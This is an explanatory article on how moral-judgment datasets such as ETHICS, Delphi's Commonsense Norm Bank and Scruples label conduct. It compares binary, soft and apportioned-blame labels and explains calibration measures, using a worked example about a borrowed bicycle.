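# Acceptable-or-unacceptable labels and apportioned blame in moral training data

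## What a moral label records and what calibration means

A moral judgment dataset is a collection of short descriptions of conduct, each paired with a verdict. Researchers use these datasets to train and test AI systems that judge conduct. Many of the datasets use a binary label, which marks an act, usually one person's, as acceptable or unacceptable. A graded label places an act or a person on a scale, for example from 0 (no blame) to 10 (the most blame possible). An apportioned label divides responsibility among the parties, usually in percentages that add up to 100, as many courts do when they set damages after an accident.

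The choice of label format matters most when both sides did something wrong, or when harm occurred though nobody did anything wrong. A binary label on one person cannot represent either situation. Richer labels might, and they might also give better-calibrated judgments, meaning judgments whose stated confidence matches how often they are right. Whether they do either depends on what a label records and on what "right" means for a moral verdict.

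### How a labelled example trains a model

A labelled example pairs a text, such as "Ben borrowed a bicycle and rode it too fast down a hill", with a label, such as "unacceptable", which the computer stores as 1. In the simplest kind of classifier, described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the program turns the text into numbers, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. A formula called the loss then measures the gap between this output and the label. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which here is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. For this example, an output of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.36, an output of 0.99 gives 0.01, and an output of 0.1 gives 2.30. The training procedure shifts the weights slightly in whichever direction lowers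 the loss, and repeats this over many examples. When someone needs a verdict instead of a probability, the standard cut-off is 0.5, so outputs of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "unacceptable".

The training loss uses only the text and label of each example. An annotator may have thought that Ben was reckless, that the lender was careless too, and that the matter was minor. If the form offered only "acceptable" and "unacceptable", the model trains on whichever one the annotator chose, without the judgments behind it.

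### Wrongness, blame and responsibility

Whether an act is acceptable is only one of several moral questions. Malle (2021) distinguishes them in *Moral Judgments*, a review of the psychological research. Wrongness is the judgment that someone intentionally violated a moral norm. Blame is criticism of a person for an act or an outcome, intended or not, and its degree depends on what the person caused, why, and whether they could and should have prevented it. Responsibility can mean causing something, having a duty, being capable of moral choice, or deserving blame, and Malle reports that moral psychologists have almost entirely abandoned it as a measure. In an apportioned label, it means being answerable for a harm through some fault of one's own.

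The same review offers a decent argument for two-valued labels, which is that people mostly treat permissibility as a yes-or-no matter. In a billion-word corpus of American English, Malle found "bad" 216 times more often in phrases that imply degrees ("how bad", "pretty bad") than in categorical use, while for "permissible" and similar words the ratio was between 0.2 and 1.5. A binary label is therefore a natural way to record permissibility but a poor way to record blame, because people blame in degrees and experiments show that blame depends on partly different facts from wrongness. Binary labels also fit lapses badly. Among 100 randomly drawn uses of "morally wrong", Malle found only one that arguably referred to something unintentional, so people may well blame a friend who forgot to give a warning without calling the forgetting morally wrong.

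### Ana, Ben and the bicycle

Ben borrows Ana's bicycle. Ana forgets to mention that it has a faulty brake, Ben rides too fast, and he gets hurt. Both are at fault. If instead Ana had no reason to suspect the brake, it failed without warning, and Ben got hurt despite riding with care, neither would be at fault. Since each person either is or isn't at fault, there are two other possible cases, one in which only Ana is at fault and one in which only Ben is.

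| | Ben is at fault | Ben is not at fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Ana is at fault** | Shared fault: Ana forgets to mention the brake, Ben rides too fast | Ana's sole fault: Ana forgets to mention the brake, Ben rides with care |
| **Ana is not at fault** | Ben's sole fault: the brake works, Ben rides too fast | Faultlessness: the brake fails without warning, Ben rides with care |

A binary label on Ben records whether he was at fault (the column) but not whether Ana was (the row). Ben gets "unacceptable" whether he alone caused the crash or Ana shared the fault, and "acceptable" whether Ana alone caused it or neither was at fault. A separate binary label on Ana would distinguish all four cases, so this loss comes from attaching one verdict to a situation involving two people. Two binary labels would still omit how badly each of them fell short.

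The four cells match four of the verdicts used on the Reddit forum r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a conflict they were in and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), a study in which language models argue over these posts, defines the four verdicts by whether the blame falls on the poster, the other party, both (ESH, "Everyone Sucks Here") or neither (NAH, "No Assholes Here"). A fifth verdict covers posts with too little information.

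The way dataset builders convert such votes into a binary label affects the result. Suppose Ben posts the shared-fault version, and of 100 voters 35 blame Ben alone, 25 blame Ana alone and 40 blame both. Counting every vote that blames Ben, alone or jointly, gives 75 percent "unacceptable". Discarding the shared-fault votes gives 35 out of 60, or 58 percent. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses the second method for a dataset of 1,618 dilemmas, keeping only the votes that blame the poster alone or the other party alone. It reports that these make up 98.6 percent of all votes, but its figures for the two verdicts, 63 and 27 percent, add up to only 90 percent, so a tenth of the votes may have been discarded.

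Binary labels are more reliable than finer-grained verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), two people sorted 100 chatbot answers to forum dilemmas into five verdicts, using a sample that deliberately included many ambiguous answers. They agreed on the verdict for 66.1 percent of the answers, and on whether the answer faulted the narrator for 88.7 percent. Fewer categories leave fewer ways to disagree, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, also rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Much of the disagreement was between "narrator at fault" and "everyone at fault", a distinction that a binary label on the narrator removes, so the gain in reliability comes partly from dropping the question that the raters found hard.

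### Four meanings of 0.5

Suppose a system gives Ben's riding a score of 0.5. That number could be any of four things.

| What 0.5 measures | Example |
| --- | --- |
| The model's uncertainty | The text omits Ben's speed. Of 100 similar training stories, 50 had a unanimous "unacceptable" and 50 a unanimous "acceptable". |
| Disagreement among people | The text is complete. Of 100 readers, 50 find Ben's riding unacceptable and 50 do not. |
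| Ben's level of fault | All 100 readers agree that Ben did wrong, and each rates it 5 out of 10. |
| Ben's share of fault | All 100 readers assign 50 percent of the responsibility to Ben and 50 percent to Ana. |

Different facts change each number. Adding Ben's speed to the text would move an uncertain model's prediction towards 0 or 1, but it wouldn't change the split among readers who already know the speed and still disagree. Ben's level of fault can also change while his share stays the same. His share could be half whether he and Ana each committed a trivial lapse, 1 out of 10, or each behaved outrageously, 9 out of 10. In the no-fault version, Ben's level of fault is 0 and he has no share, because there is no fault to divide.

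Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) explain in *SCRUPLES*, a dataset of stories and votes from the same forum, how classifiers confuse uncertainty with disagreement. Most classifiers output a single probability for each verdict, so 0.5 may mean a 50 percent chance that everyone picks the verdict or a certainty that half of them will. They have the model output one positive number per verdict instead, and these numbers need not add up to 1. Their proportions give the expected split of votes, and their size gives the confidence in that split. For a two-way question, outputs of 1 and 1 mean an expected split of half and half, with every other split just as likely. Outputs of 50 and 50 mean half and half, give or take about 5 percentage points. This method separates uncertainty from disagreement, but it cannot help with level or share, because the votes in the training data never measured them.

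### Hard and soft labels

When several people judge the same story, a hard label keeps only the majority verdict, while a soft label keeps the fraction of people who chose each verdict. If 60 of 100 people find Ben's riding unacceptable, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.6.

With a soft label, cross-entropy weights the loss for each verdict by its share of the votes, so a model that gives the majority verdict probability q has a loss of −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). This is lowest at q = 0.6, where it is 0.67, and rises to 1.85 at q = 0.99. With the hard label, the loss is 0.51 at q = 0.6 and only 0.01 at q = 0.99. Hard labels therefore push a model towards certainty about a story on which four in ten people disagree with the majority.

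In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) trained otherwise identical classifiers both ways on three datasets, which covered logical relations between sentences, politeness, and hard-to-recognise photographs. Soft labels did not measurably reduce accuracy, and on the sentence data they raised it from 51.8 to 55.3 percent. They also brought the outputs closer to the human votes. The abstract reports an average improvement of 32 percent in this closeness, but the detailed results show 32 percent only for the photographs, 13 percent for the sentences and 16 percent for politeness. None of the three tasks is a moral one, so the result applies to Ben and Ana only by analogy.

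Soft labels need enough voters. If 60 percent of a community would condemn Ben, most voters in a random sample of five will still side with him about 32 percent of the time, and the soft label from those five is nearly as unreliable as the hard one. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) reports, again for photographs, that training on individual votes in turn works better than training on their average when each example has few votes. The two methods perform equally well with full vote distributions. The votes do not measure severity in either case. If all 100 readers condemn Ben, the soft label is 1.0 whether he rode slightly too fast or raced down the hill drunk.

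### Calibration and the Brier score

A model is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80 out of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8 should be correct. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), which uses this example, reports that the neural networks of the time were typically overconfident. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. It is computed by sorting predictions into bins by confidence, taking the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size.

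The Brier score works on single predictions. It is the average squared difference between the probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 or 0:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

Take ten stories, seven labeled "unacceptable" (1) and three labeled "acceptable" (0). A model that outputs 0.7 every time has a Brier score of (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) / 10 = 0.21. A model that outputs 1.0 every time scores (7 × 0² + 3 × 1²) / 10 = 0.30, which is worse because the Brier score penalizes unjustified certainty. A model that outputs 0.9 for the seven and 0.1 for the three scores 0.01. The constant 0.7 is perfectly calibrated on these ten stories but useless for telling them apart, so it scores better than the second model and worse than the third.

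Brier (1950) designed the score for weather forecasters in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. The original version adds the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives double the modern figure. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, with rain on three occasions, a constant forecast of 30 percent scored 0.42 and the forecaster's actual forecasts scored 0.19. Brier warned that forecasters could not beat the system by giving zeros and ones without good grounds.

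### The need for a stated target

A rain forecast can be checked against whether it rained, but no later event shows whether Ben was in the wrong. Even if an inspection establishes that the brake failed and that Ana knew of the fault, the verdict on Ana and Ben remains a judgment about those facts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva write that "correctness" is undefined in normative judgment, so nobody can dismiss a shifting verdict as noise around a known truth. Someone therefore has to choose where the y in the Brier formula comes from.

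Measuring calibration against the majority verdict is misleading when people disagree. Suppose 100 stories each split readers 70 to 30 in favour of "unacceptable". A model that predicts the votes perfectly outputs 0.7 each time. The majority label is "unacceptable" for all 100, so the model is 100 percent accurate but only 70 percent confident, which gives it a calibration error of 0.30. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, using sentence pairs with 100 human votes each. A perfect predictor of the votes had a calibration error of 0.25, against 0.14 for an ordinary trained model. Rescaling the ordinary model's confidence, a standard correction, cut its calibration error to 0.03 but only reduced its average distance from the human votes from 0.26 to 0.22.

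Baan and colleagues propose using the vote distribution itself as the target. Calibration measures are easy to adapt to this. Leznik (2026), in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*, replaces the fraction of hard labels in each bin with the average soft label, and notes that the Brier score accepts soft labels without modification. The votes can come from a forum or from a recruited sample. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, compared models' choices in 20 dilemmas with the proportions in a survey of 132 people. A model that meets such a target predicts well what those voters think, but this doesn't establish whether they are the right people to ask.

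Another candidate is a small panel whose members read closely and apply written definitions. Panels can rate levels and shares of fault, which a vote on a verdict cannot supply. They can also give reasons, which may differ even when verdicts match. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), human annotators agreed with one another on 88 percent of final labels and most models tracked the majority closely, but the models gave different moral grounds from the humans. Predictions of a panel's ratings need a different measure from predictions of its verdicts. Ben's share of fault is a quantity, so a prediction of 50 percent is off by 10 points if the panel's average is 60. Calibration applies only to a probability about that quantity, such as a 70 percent chance that the panel puts Ben's share above half.

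Consistency across retellings can be checked without a human verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 forum dilemmas, had a language model rewrite them while preserving the conflict, and collected verdicts from four other models. Small edits changed 7.5 percent of verdicts, which is within the range of 4 to 13 percent that changed when the models judged the same text again. Shifting the point of view, for instance from "I" to "the main person", changed 24.3 percent. If a retelling preserves everything morally relevant, two opposite verdicts on Ben cannot both be right. But a model that condemned Ben in every version of the story, including the one where the brake fails without warning, would pass this test.

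## ETHICS and Delphi: datasets of acceptable and unacceptable acts

Many of the binary labels now in use come from ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 short texts that Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*. It has separate parts on justice, duties, virtues, well-being and "commonsense morality". The commonsense part labels about 21,800 examples "wrong" or "not wrong", depending on whether the narrator did something they clearly should not have done.

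About half of these examples are one or two sentences long. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, wrote one text in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and another in which the narrator does nothing clearly wrong. Five other workers then labelled each example, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. The researchers avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing. They also assumed ordinary circumstances, so "I broke into a building" counts as wrong even though a firefighter might have to do it.

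Under this wording, "wrong" covers only clear violations, while "not wrong" covers everything from kindness to acts that people find dubious. A model that outputs "not wrong" for Ben's bicycle ride has predicted only that the ride was not clearly wrong, not that it was fine.

The four-of-five rule has probably also let some contested examples through. If a population is evenly split on an example, five people drawn at random will still divide 4–1 or 5–0 in 37.5 percent of draws.

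The longer examples, of one to six paragraphs, come from r/AmItheAsshole. For each verdict, Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes of the comments that gave it. They kept posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95 percent agreement, and removed highly political or sexual posts. This filter is much stricter than the one for short examples, but upvotes aren't independent judgments, because readers cast them after seeing what others wrote.

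### Votes that blame both parties or neither

The forum has five verdicts, while ETHICS has two labels. In their appendix, Hendrycks and colleagues describe the votes only as "wrong or not wrong" and do not say how they handled shared-fault and no-fault votes. They counted every comment "with a clear judgement about whether the poster was in the wrong". Both kinds of vote fit that description, because a shared-fault vote blames the poster along with the other party and a no-fault vote clears the poster. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore probably merged these votes into the two labels, but they may have used only the votes that blame one side.

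The choice can determine whether a story enters the dataset. Suppose Ben posts the shared-fault version of his story and 200 people vote, with 30 blaming him alone, 165 blaming both him and Ana, and 5 blaming Ana alone.

| Treatment of shared-fault votes | Leading verdict | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as "wrong" | "Wrong", 195 of 200 (97.5 percent) | Kept, with the label "wrong" |
| Discard them | "Wrong", 30 of 35 (86 percent) | Dropped |
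| Count them as a separate verdict | "Both at fault", 165 of 200 (82.5 percent) | Dropped |

If the researchers merged the votes, ETHICS gives the same label to stories in which nearly everyone blamed both sides and stories in which nearly everyone blamed the poster alone. If they did not, it contains few shared-fault stories. In either case, a model trained on ETHICS cannot learn from it to tell shared fault from the poster's fault alone, but anyone relabeling the old examples would need to know whether the votes were merged.

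### The test on contentious stories

Hendrycks and colleagues also collected about 1,000 long stories on which the forum was split, with agreement between 40 and 60 percent. They left these unlabeled and used them only to test whether models trained on the clear cases would be less confident about the contentious ones.

The measure was AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model is less sure about a randomly chosen contentious story than about a randomly chosen clear one. Chance is 50 percent and a perfect score is 100 percent. Three language models of the time scored 58 percent (BERT-large), 69 percent (RoBERTa-large) and 56 percent (ALBERT-xxlarge). Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that all three were poor at distinguishing contentious stories from clear ones.

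This is good evidence that a model can be accurate on clear cases without being able to tell which cases are unclear. RoBERTa-large got 90.4 percent of the ordinary commonsense test right, yet in almost a third of pairs it was less certain about the clear story than the contentious one. But the test doesn't show that binary labels caused the failure, because all the models trained on the same data and none had richer labels. The models had also never seen a contentious long story, were weak by later standards, and could read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words).

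The filter may well matter more than the label format. On a story with at least 95 percent agreement, a soft label is at least 0.95 or at most 0.05, which is almost the same as a hard label. So switching to soft labels without restoring the discarded stories would have changed little. A fair experiment would train the same model on unfiltered stories, once with each kind of label, as Singh and colleagues did for non-moral tasks.

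AUROC also measures only how a model ranks stories by confidence, so a model that put 0.99 on clear stories and 0.98 on contentious ones would score perfectly while being badly overconfident about the contentious ones. A contentious story is also not the same as a shared-fault story. Voters may split evenly over whether Ben alone or Ana alone was to blame, or agree almost unanimously that both were.

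Uncertain outputs from such a model do not measure severity either. In an error analysis of a smaller model, BERT-base, Hendrycks and colleagues tried the sentence "I advised Lauren to get her ovaries sterilized to improve the gene pool". The model gave a 55 percent probability that this was clearly wrong. Changing "Lauren" to "Ruth" has no bearing on how bad the advice was, but it lowered the probability to 46 percent, which reverses the verdict at the usual cut-off.

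The accuracy scores from 2020 are now outdated. RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell to 63.4 percent on a harder test, made of examples that two small models had found most difficult. GPT-3, given a few examples in its prompt and no further training, scored 73.3 percent on the ordinary test and 66.0 percent on the harder one.

### Delphi and the Commonsense Norm Bank

A year later, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) described Delphi, a system that would judge any act a user typed in. Delphi answered "helping a friend" with "it's good" and "helping a friend spread fake news" with "it's bad". The public demo had received more than four million queries by the paper's 2022 revision.

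Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgments. The journal version of the Delphi paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), lists four sources for the data.

| Source | Entries | Content | Original label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" | Three classes, plus the wording of the rule |
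| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short narratives with a moral and an immoral act | Two classes |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts, recast as acts of saying or posting something | Two classes |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short commonsense examples only | Two classes |

The project originally had a fifth source, pairs of acts from Scruples, used to train Delphi to pick the more acceptable act in each pair. The journal article leaves out this comparison mode, the only part of the project that ranked acts instead of classifying them.

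Delphi's labels seem more detailed than those in ETHICS. The yes/no mode has 478,000 entries, and each label indicates whether society would agree with a claim such as "women cannot be scientists". The free-form mode has about 1.2 million entries, which label an act as positive, negative or "discretionary" (up to the individual) and include a phrase such as "it is rude".

Much of this extra detail adds little to a binary label. For the three smaller sources, Jiang and colleagues derived the phrases from the binary labels, in two of them by picking from a handwritten list, so the wording adds no human judgment. For their main accuracy measure on free-form answers, they merged "positive" with "discretionary". They also sorted about 1,000 phrases into two groups, so "rude", "disgusting" and "wrong" all count as negative.

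The discretionary class covers acts that raise no strong moral question, such as what to wear. It does not fit the no-fault version of the bicycle story, where somebody got hurt and the question of blame does arise, even though nobody is to blame. A user could ask Delphi about Ana's silence and Ben's speed in two separate queries but would not learn how serious each lapse was, as with any pair of binary labels.

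In the main evaluation, crowdworkers judged whether answers to 1,000 unseen Norm Bank queries were plausible. Delphi scored 92.8 percent, GPT-3 scored 60.2 percent without examples, and GPT-4 later scored 79.5 percent. A further experiment with 259 handmade situations is more informative about degrees of acceptability. When the researchers added context to a simple act, Delphi's judgment always shifted in the same direction as people's judgments, but agreement was 74.5 percent when the size of the shift also had to match.

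### The critique by Talat and colleagues

*On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2022) argues that no system of this kind is safe, however accurate it becomes. Its main objection is to the step from describing opinions to issuing verdicts. A survey can show that most respondents disapprove of an act, but a machine's answer that "it's wrong" is guidance on how to regard the act, which makes the machine normative whatever its builders intended.

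Talat and colleagues also object to averaging moral judgments. When many people guess the weight of an ox, the mean comes close to the truth because the ox has one weight that a scale can confirm. Moral questions have no such check, and the majority may be prejudiced. They give the example of hostility to Roma people, which is widespread in parts of Europe and could be learned by a model from crowd judgments. Diverse judgments make a dataset valuable as a description, but they lead to contradictions when someone tries to extract a single set of norms from it.

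Other objections are that a short text omits context that may change the verdict, and that some Norm Bank entries aren't about morality. For example, Delphi answers "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy. Finally, people revise their ethics by arguing, and a user can't argue with a verdict that no particular person holds or takes responsibility for.

In the 2022 revision of their preprint, Jiang and colleagues discuss possible counterarguments, including whether generating judgments reinforces norms. In the journal article, they maintain that Delphi predicts what its participants, mostly educated white Americans, would say, and that releasing these judgments does not endorse them. They accept that crowd opinion needs correction and draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed adjusting principles and everyday judgments to fit each other. As a first attempt at correction, they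 retrained Delphi with about 200,000 additional answers to user queries, many of them about race and gender. After retraining, Delphi's failure rate on a test of whether it affirmed basic rights for 213 social groups fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percent. They also write that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on everyday conduct.

The reply is convincing about the dataset but weaker about the demo. A collection of judgments can be purely descriptive, but the demo gave people who typed in a dilemma a verdict without showing how many participants would have disagreed. Reducing one kind of bias also doesn't let users contest an answer.

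Most of the critique would also apply to richer labels. If 100 people assign Ben an average of 60 percent of the responsibility, that figure is still an average of opinions, with no scale to check it against. It may even mislead more than an acceptable-or-unacceptable label, because a percentage looks like a measurement. A vote distribution is less misleading because it shows the disagreement that an average hides. The choice of format doesn't determine whose opinions to collect or who is accountable for the result.

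### The case for binary labels

One argument for binary labels is that people agree on them. People who disagree about how much blame someone deserves for kicking a dog may still all call it wrong, so the label is easy to collect and score. Hendrycks and colleagues checked the short commonsense examples in ETHICS by having ten workers in India judge each one. The majority matched the original label 93.9 percent of the time, and the researchers suspected that many of the mismatches came from idioms and misunderstandings.

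*JETHICS* (Takeshita and Rzepka, 2025) is a Japanese dataset of about 78,000 examples built by the same method as ETHICS. Its annotators reached a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.74 on whether acts were acceptable, but only 0.18 on which of two situations involved more well-being. This suggests that asking annotators to judge degrees can make their labels less reliable. It is weak evidence about blame, though, because what makes people happy is a more personal matter than whether an act is acceptable.

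Agreement is high partly because both teams asked workers to write examples with a definite label and then removed those on which annotators split. The results show that there are many clear cases, which may be enough for teaching a system ordinary decency, but not that a binary label suits the cases that were left out. Agreement that an act is unacceptable also doesn't show how bad it is. One JETHICS example, about a parent who cooks a garlic stir-fry for a daughter's lunch before her date, is labeled "unacceptable", the same label an assault would get.

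For well-being, ETHICS uses rankings instead of verdicts or numerical ratings. Hendrycks and colleagues had workers rank situations from more to less pleasant because they saw well-being as having "distinct shades". They avoided a numerical scale partly because a coarse one would make similarly good situations hard to label. Wrongness has shades too, and they could have recorded them by asking workers which of two acts was worse.

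The second argument for binary labels is that an agent must either act or refrain. A system must either send an insulting message or withhold it, but that doesn't mean its training labels should have only two values. Suppose that wrongly sending the message would be nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it. The system should then withhold it whenever the probability that sending is wrong exceeds 10 percent. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50 percent. To decide well, the system needs a calibrated probability and some idea of severity. Binary labels can train it to estimate the probability, provided the data includes uncertain cases, but they don't record severity.

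Many decisions are also choices among several options. Jiang and colleagues needed to rank options in one experiment, where they used the preprint version of Delphi to guide a story generator. The generator proposed five next sentences, and they subtracted Delphi's negative score from its positive score for each and took the highest result. When several candidates scored above 0.999, they chose one of those at random. A system can also ask for advice before acting, and Hendrycks and colleagues write that it should detect likely disagreement and take it into account.

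The best of the three arguments is that people can decide whether an act is permissible without dividing blame. Ben should not ride a borrowed bicycle recklessly down a hill, whether or not Ana mentioned the brake. If he asks beforehand whether he may do this, a yes or no fully answers his question, and Ana's share of the blame is irrelevant. This fits Malle's finding that people treat permissibility as a yes-or-no matter.

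But the argument covers only part of ETHICS. A binary label is defensible for the short examples, which concern whether the narrator should have done something, and it would be for most of Delphi's queries too. ETHICS also applies that label to the forum stories, where voters look back on a quarrel between the narrator and someone else and judge fault. The label omits the other person's conduct, which the voters were also asked to judge.

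### Reuse in 2025 and 2026

These datasets are still widely used. *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey of 45 datasets by Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues, reports that the "vast majority" can be traced back to ETHICS, Scruples and Social Chemistry. However, its table lists 18 of the 45 as independent. The other 27, or 60 percent, are the three originals and datasets connected to them or to one another.

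ETHICS has spread most widely through MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions that developers have used to compare language models. Clausen and colleagues point out that MMLU's moral questions refer to standards in the United States in 2020. OpenAI's translated version and the later Global-MMLU present those questions in other languages without adapting them to the cultures of the people who speak them.

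Newer datasets that reuse examples from older ones also inherit their flaws. Clausen and colleagues name three: giving little or no information about the annotators, relying on untrained workers to turn philosophical theories into examples, and treating crowd opinion as the correct answer. They recommend reporting "agreement" with people instead of "accuracy", and building new datasets from scratch. The one-person label spreads the same way, because a later project that copies a story with its verdict can't recover the votes against the other party.

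Recent models do well on the clear cases. In Takeshita and Rzepka's tests, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, got 94.3 percent of the Japanese commonsense examples right, so this kind of test can do little to distinguish newer models. Hendrycks and colleagues' contentious stories have no label and so do not count toward the accuracy score.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) tested whether models need the human labels. The researchers converted samples from the Norm Bank and ETHICS into true-or-false statements, such as "What I did was clearly wrong". Without using the human answers, an algorithm then searched for a set of answers that were free of contradictions and where a language model could predict each answer from the others. On the commonsense examples, this raised the accuracy of one small model, Mistral-7B, from 67 to 96 percent.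 On the Norm Bank and most of the ETHICS tasks, models trained on their own answers performed about as well as models trained on human labels.

The likely explanation is that models learn ordinary moral verdicts from their pretraining text. Some may also have seen the test examples, since ETHICS has been public since 2020. Either way, another large set of clear binary verdicts would teach a current model little. The experiment doesn't show whether models can also label shared fault themselves, because none of its statements required judging a second person's fault.

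## Scruples: a forum's five verdicts as training data

Lourie and colleagues built Scruples from the forum that supplied the long stories in ETHICS. Unlike ETHICS, Scruples labels the contested stories and keeps all five verdicts, so its votes cover the other party's conduct as well as the narrator's. Researchers can therefore measure how much information a binary label discards and test whether a model learns more from the full vote.

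### From comments to labels

The forum, r/AmItheAsshole, accepts non-violent conflicts and tells posters to "give us both sides of the story", according to the self-description reproduced in *Assessing Cognitive Linguistic Influences in the Assignment of Blame* (Zhou, Smith and Lee, 2021). Readers vote in comments, usually with one of five abbreviations: YTA ("You're the Asshole"), NTA ("Not the Asshole"), ESH if everyone is at fault, NAH if no one is, or INFO if the reader needs to know more. After 18 hours, the verdict in the top-voted comment becomes the official one. The forum now has 2.8 million visitors a week, according to *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (Chen, Shin and colleagues, 2026).

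Lourie and colleagues counted the verdicts in comments instead of using the official verdict. They took posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and wrote search patterns that found the acronyms, or phrases such as "everyone sucks here", in direct replies. If a comment contained two verdicts, the program took the first unless a word such as "but" or "however" came between them. The researchers used the original text of each post, which a bot on the forum saves, because posters sometimes edit their stories in response to comments, and the edits could give the verdict away.

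The result was 626,714 judgments on 32,766 stories. That is an average of 19 per story, but the median is eight, because a few stories attracted thousands of comments. Eight votes are too few for a reliable soft label, especially for rare verdicts. If 5 percent of the forum would choose shared fault, a random sample of eight votes will include none for that verdict about two-thirds of the time.

In one Scruples story, the poster told a door-to-door salesperson "Sorry, not interested" and closed the door before the salesperson could speak. All seven voters wrote NTA. Scruples records these as seven votes for "other is wrong", and its caption identifies the salesperson, who had only knocked, as the one in the wrong. Taken literally, NTA only clears the poster, and a voter who thinks nobody did anything wrong may not bother to write NAH. Zhou and colleagues define NTA as "author in the right,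 other party in the wrong", while Chen and colleagues define it as the poster not being at fault. So some of the "other is wrong" votes in Scruples are probably no-fault judgments.

### The information lost in a binary label

Lourie and colleagues report how often each verdict appears among the 52,433 votes in their development set, a sample of 2,500 stories they set aside for checking models. Entropy measures how much information a single vote gives, on average, to someone who knows only these frequencies. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Entropy is the sum of −p log₂ p over the five verdicts, where p is each verdict's share of the votes.

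INFO votes give no verdict on anyone, so the calculation leaves them out and divides the other frequencies by 0.979 to make them add up to 1.

| Verdict | Frequency | p, without INFO | −p log₂ p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author is wrong (YTA) | 29.8% | 0.304 | 0.522 |
| Other is wrong (NTA) | 54.4% | 0.556 | 0.471 |
| Everybody is wrong (ESH) | 4.8% | 0.049 | 0.213 |
| Nobody is wrong (NAH) | 8.9% | 0.091 | 0.314 |
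| More information needed (INFO) | 2.1% | left out | left out |
| Sum | 100% | 1.000 | 1.52 |

A binary label for whether the author was wrong groups YTA (only the author at fault) with ESH (both at fault), for a share of 0.304 + 0.049 = 0.353. It groups NTA (only the other party at fault) with NAH (no one at fault), for a share of 0.647. This label has an entropy of 0.94 bits, so it discards 0.58 of the four verdicts' 1.52 bits, or 38 percent. Merging NAH with NTA loses about 0.38 of those 0.58 bits, and merging ESH with YTA loses the rest. A second yes-or-no label, for whether the other party was wrong, would restore all 0.58 bits.

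These figures describe the pool of votes, and the loss for a single story can range from zero to 100 percent. The salesperson story has zero entropy with or without merging because all seven voters agreed. In the version of Ben's story where 30 voters blame him alone, 165 blame both him and Ana, and 5 blame Ana alone, merging reduces the entropy from 0.77 to 0.17 bits, a loss of 78 percent. If all 200 had voted ESH, the entropy would be zero both before and after merging, yet the merged label would still omit their shared judgment that Ana was at fault too. Entropy also weights each distinction only by its frequency, so it cannot show how much a distinction matters morally.

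### How later studies treat the two rare verdicts

Most later researchers using the forum have given up the distinctions that Scruples kept. Some drop the rare verdicts. Zhou and colleagues did so "for simplicity", keeping 22,795 posts, over 75 percent of their data. Their better reason was that they were testing psychological theories that contrast a perpetrator with a victim, which don't allow for two perpetrators. Russo and colleagues also dropped the rare verdicts. YTA and NTA made up 98.6 percent of their comments from late 2024, but only 84.2 percent of the votes in Scruples. Either readers now use ESH and NAH far less than they did in 2019, or the two counts were made differently.

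Other papers merge some of the verdicts. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024), a study of 6.9 million comments, combines YTA with ESH and NTA with NAH because each pair conveys "the same judgment towards the protagonist". *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) merges ESH with YTA for the same reason, that the poster is among those at fault. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) and Chen and colleagues merge in the same way. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) goes further, using only YTA and NTA and treating the top comment as the ground truth for each post.

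Merging is reasonable when the research question concerns only the poster. It becomes a problem when someone reuses the merged votes as a record of the conflict, or reads a split as a judgment on both parties. The table below shows four ways 100 people might vote on Ben's story.

| Ben alone | Ana alone | Both | Neither | "Ben is wrong" after merging | "Ben is wrong" after dropping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
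| 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | No votes left |
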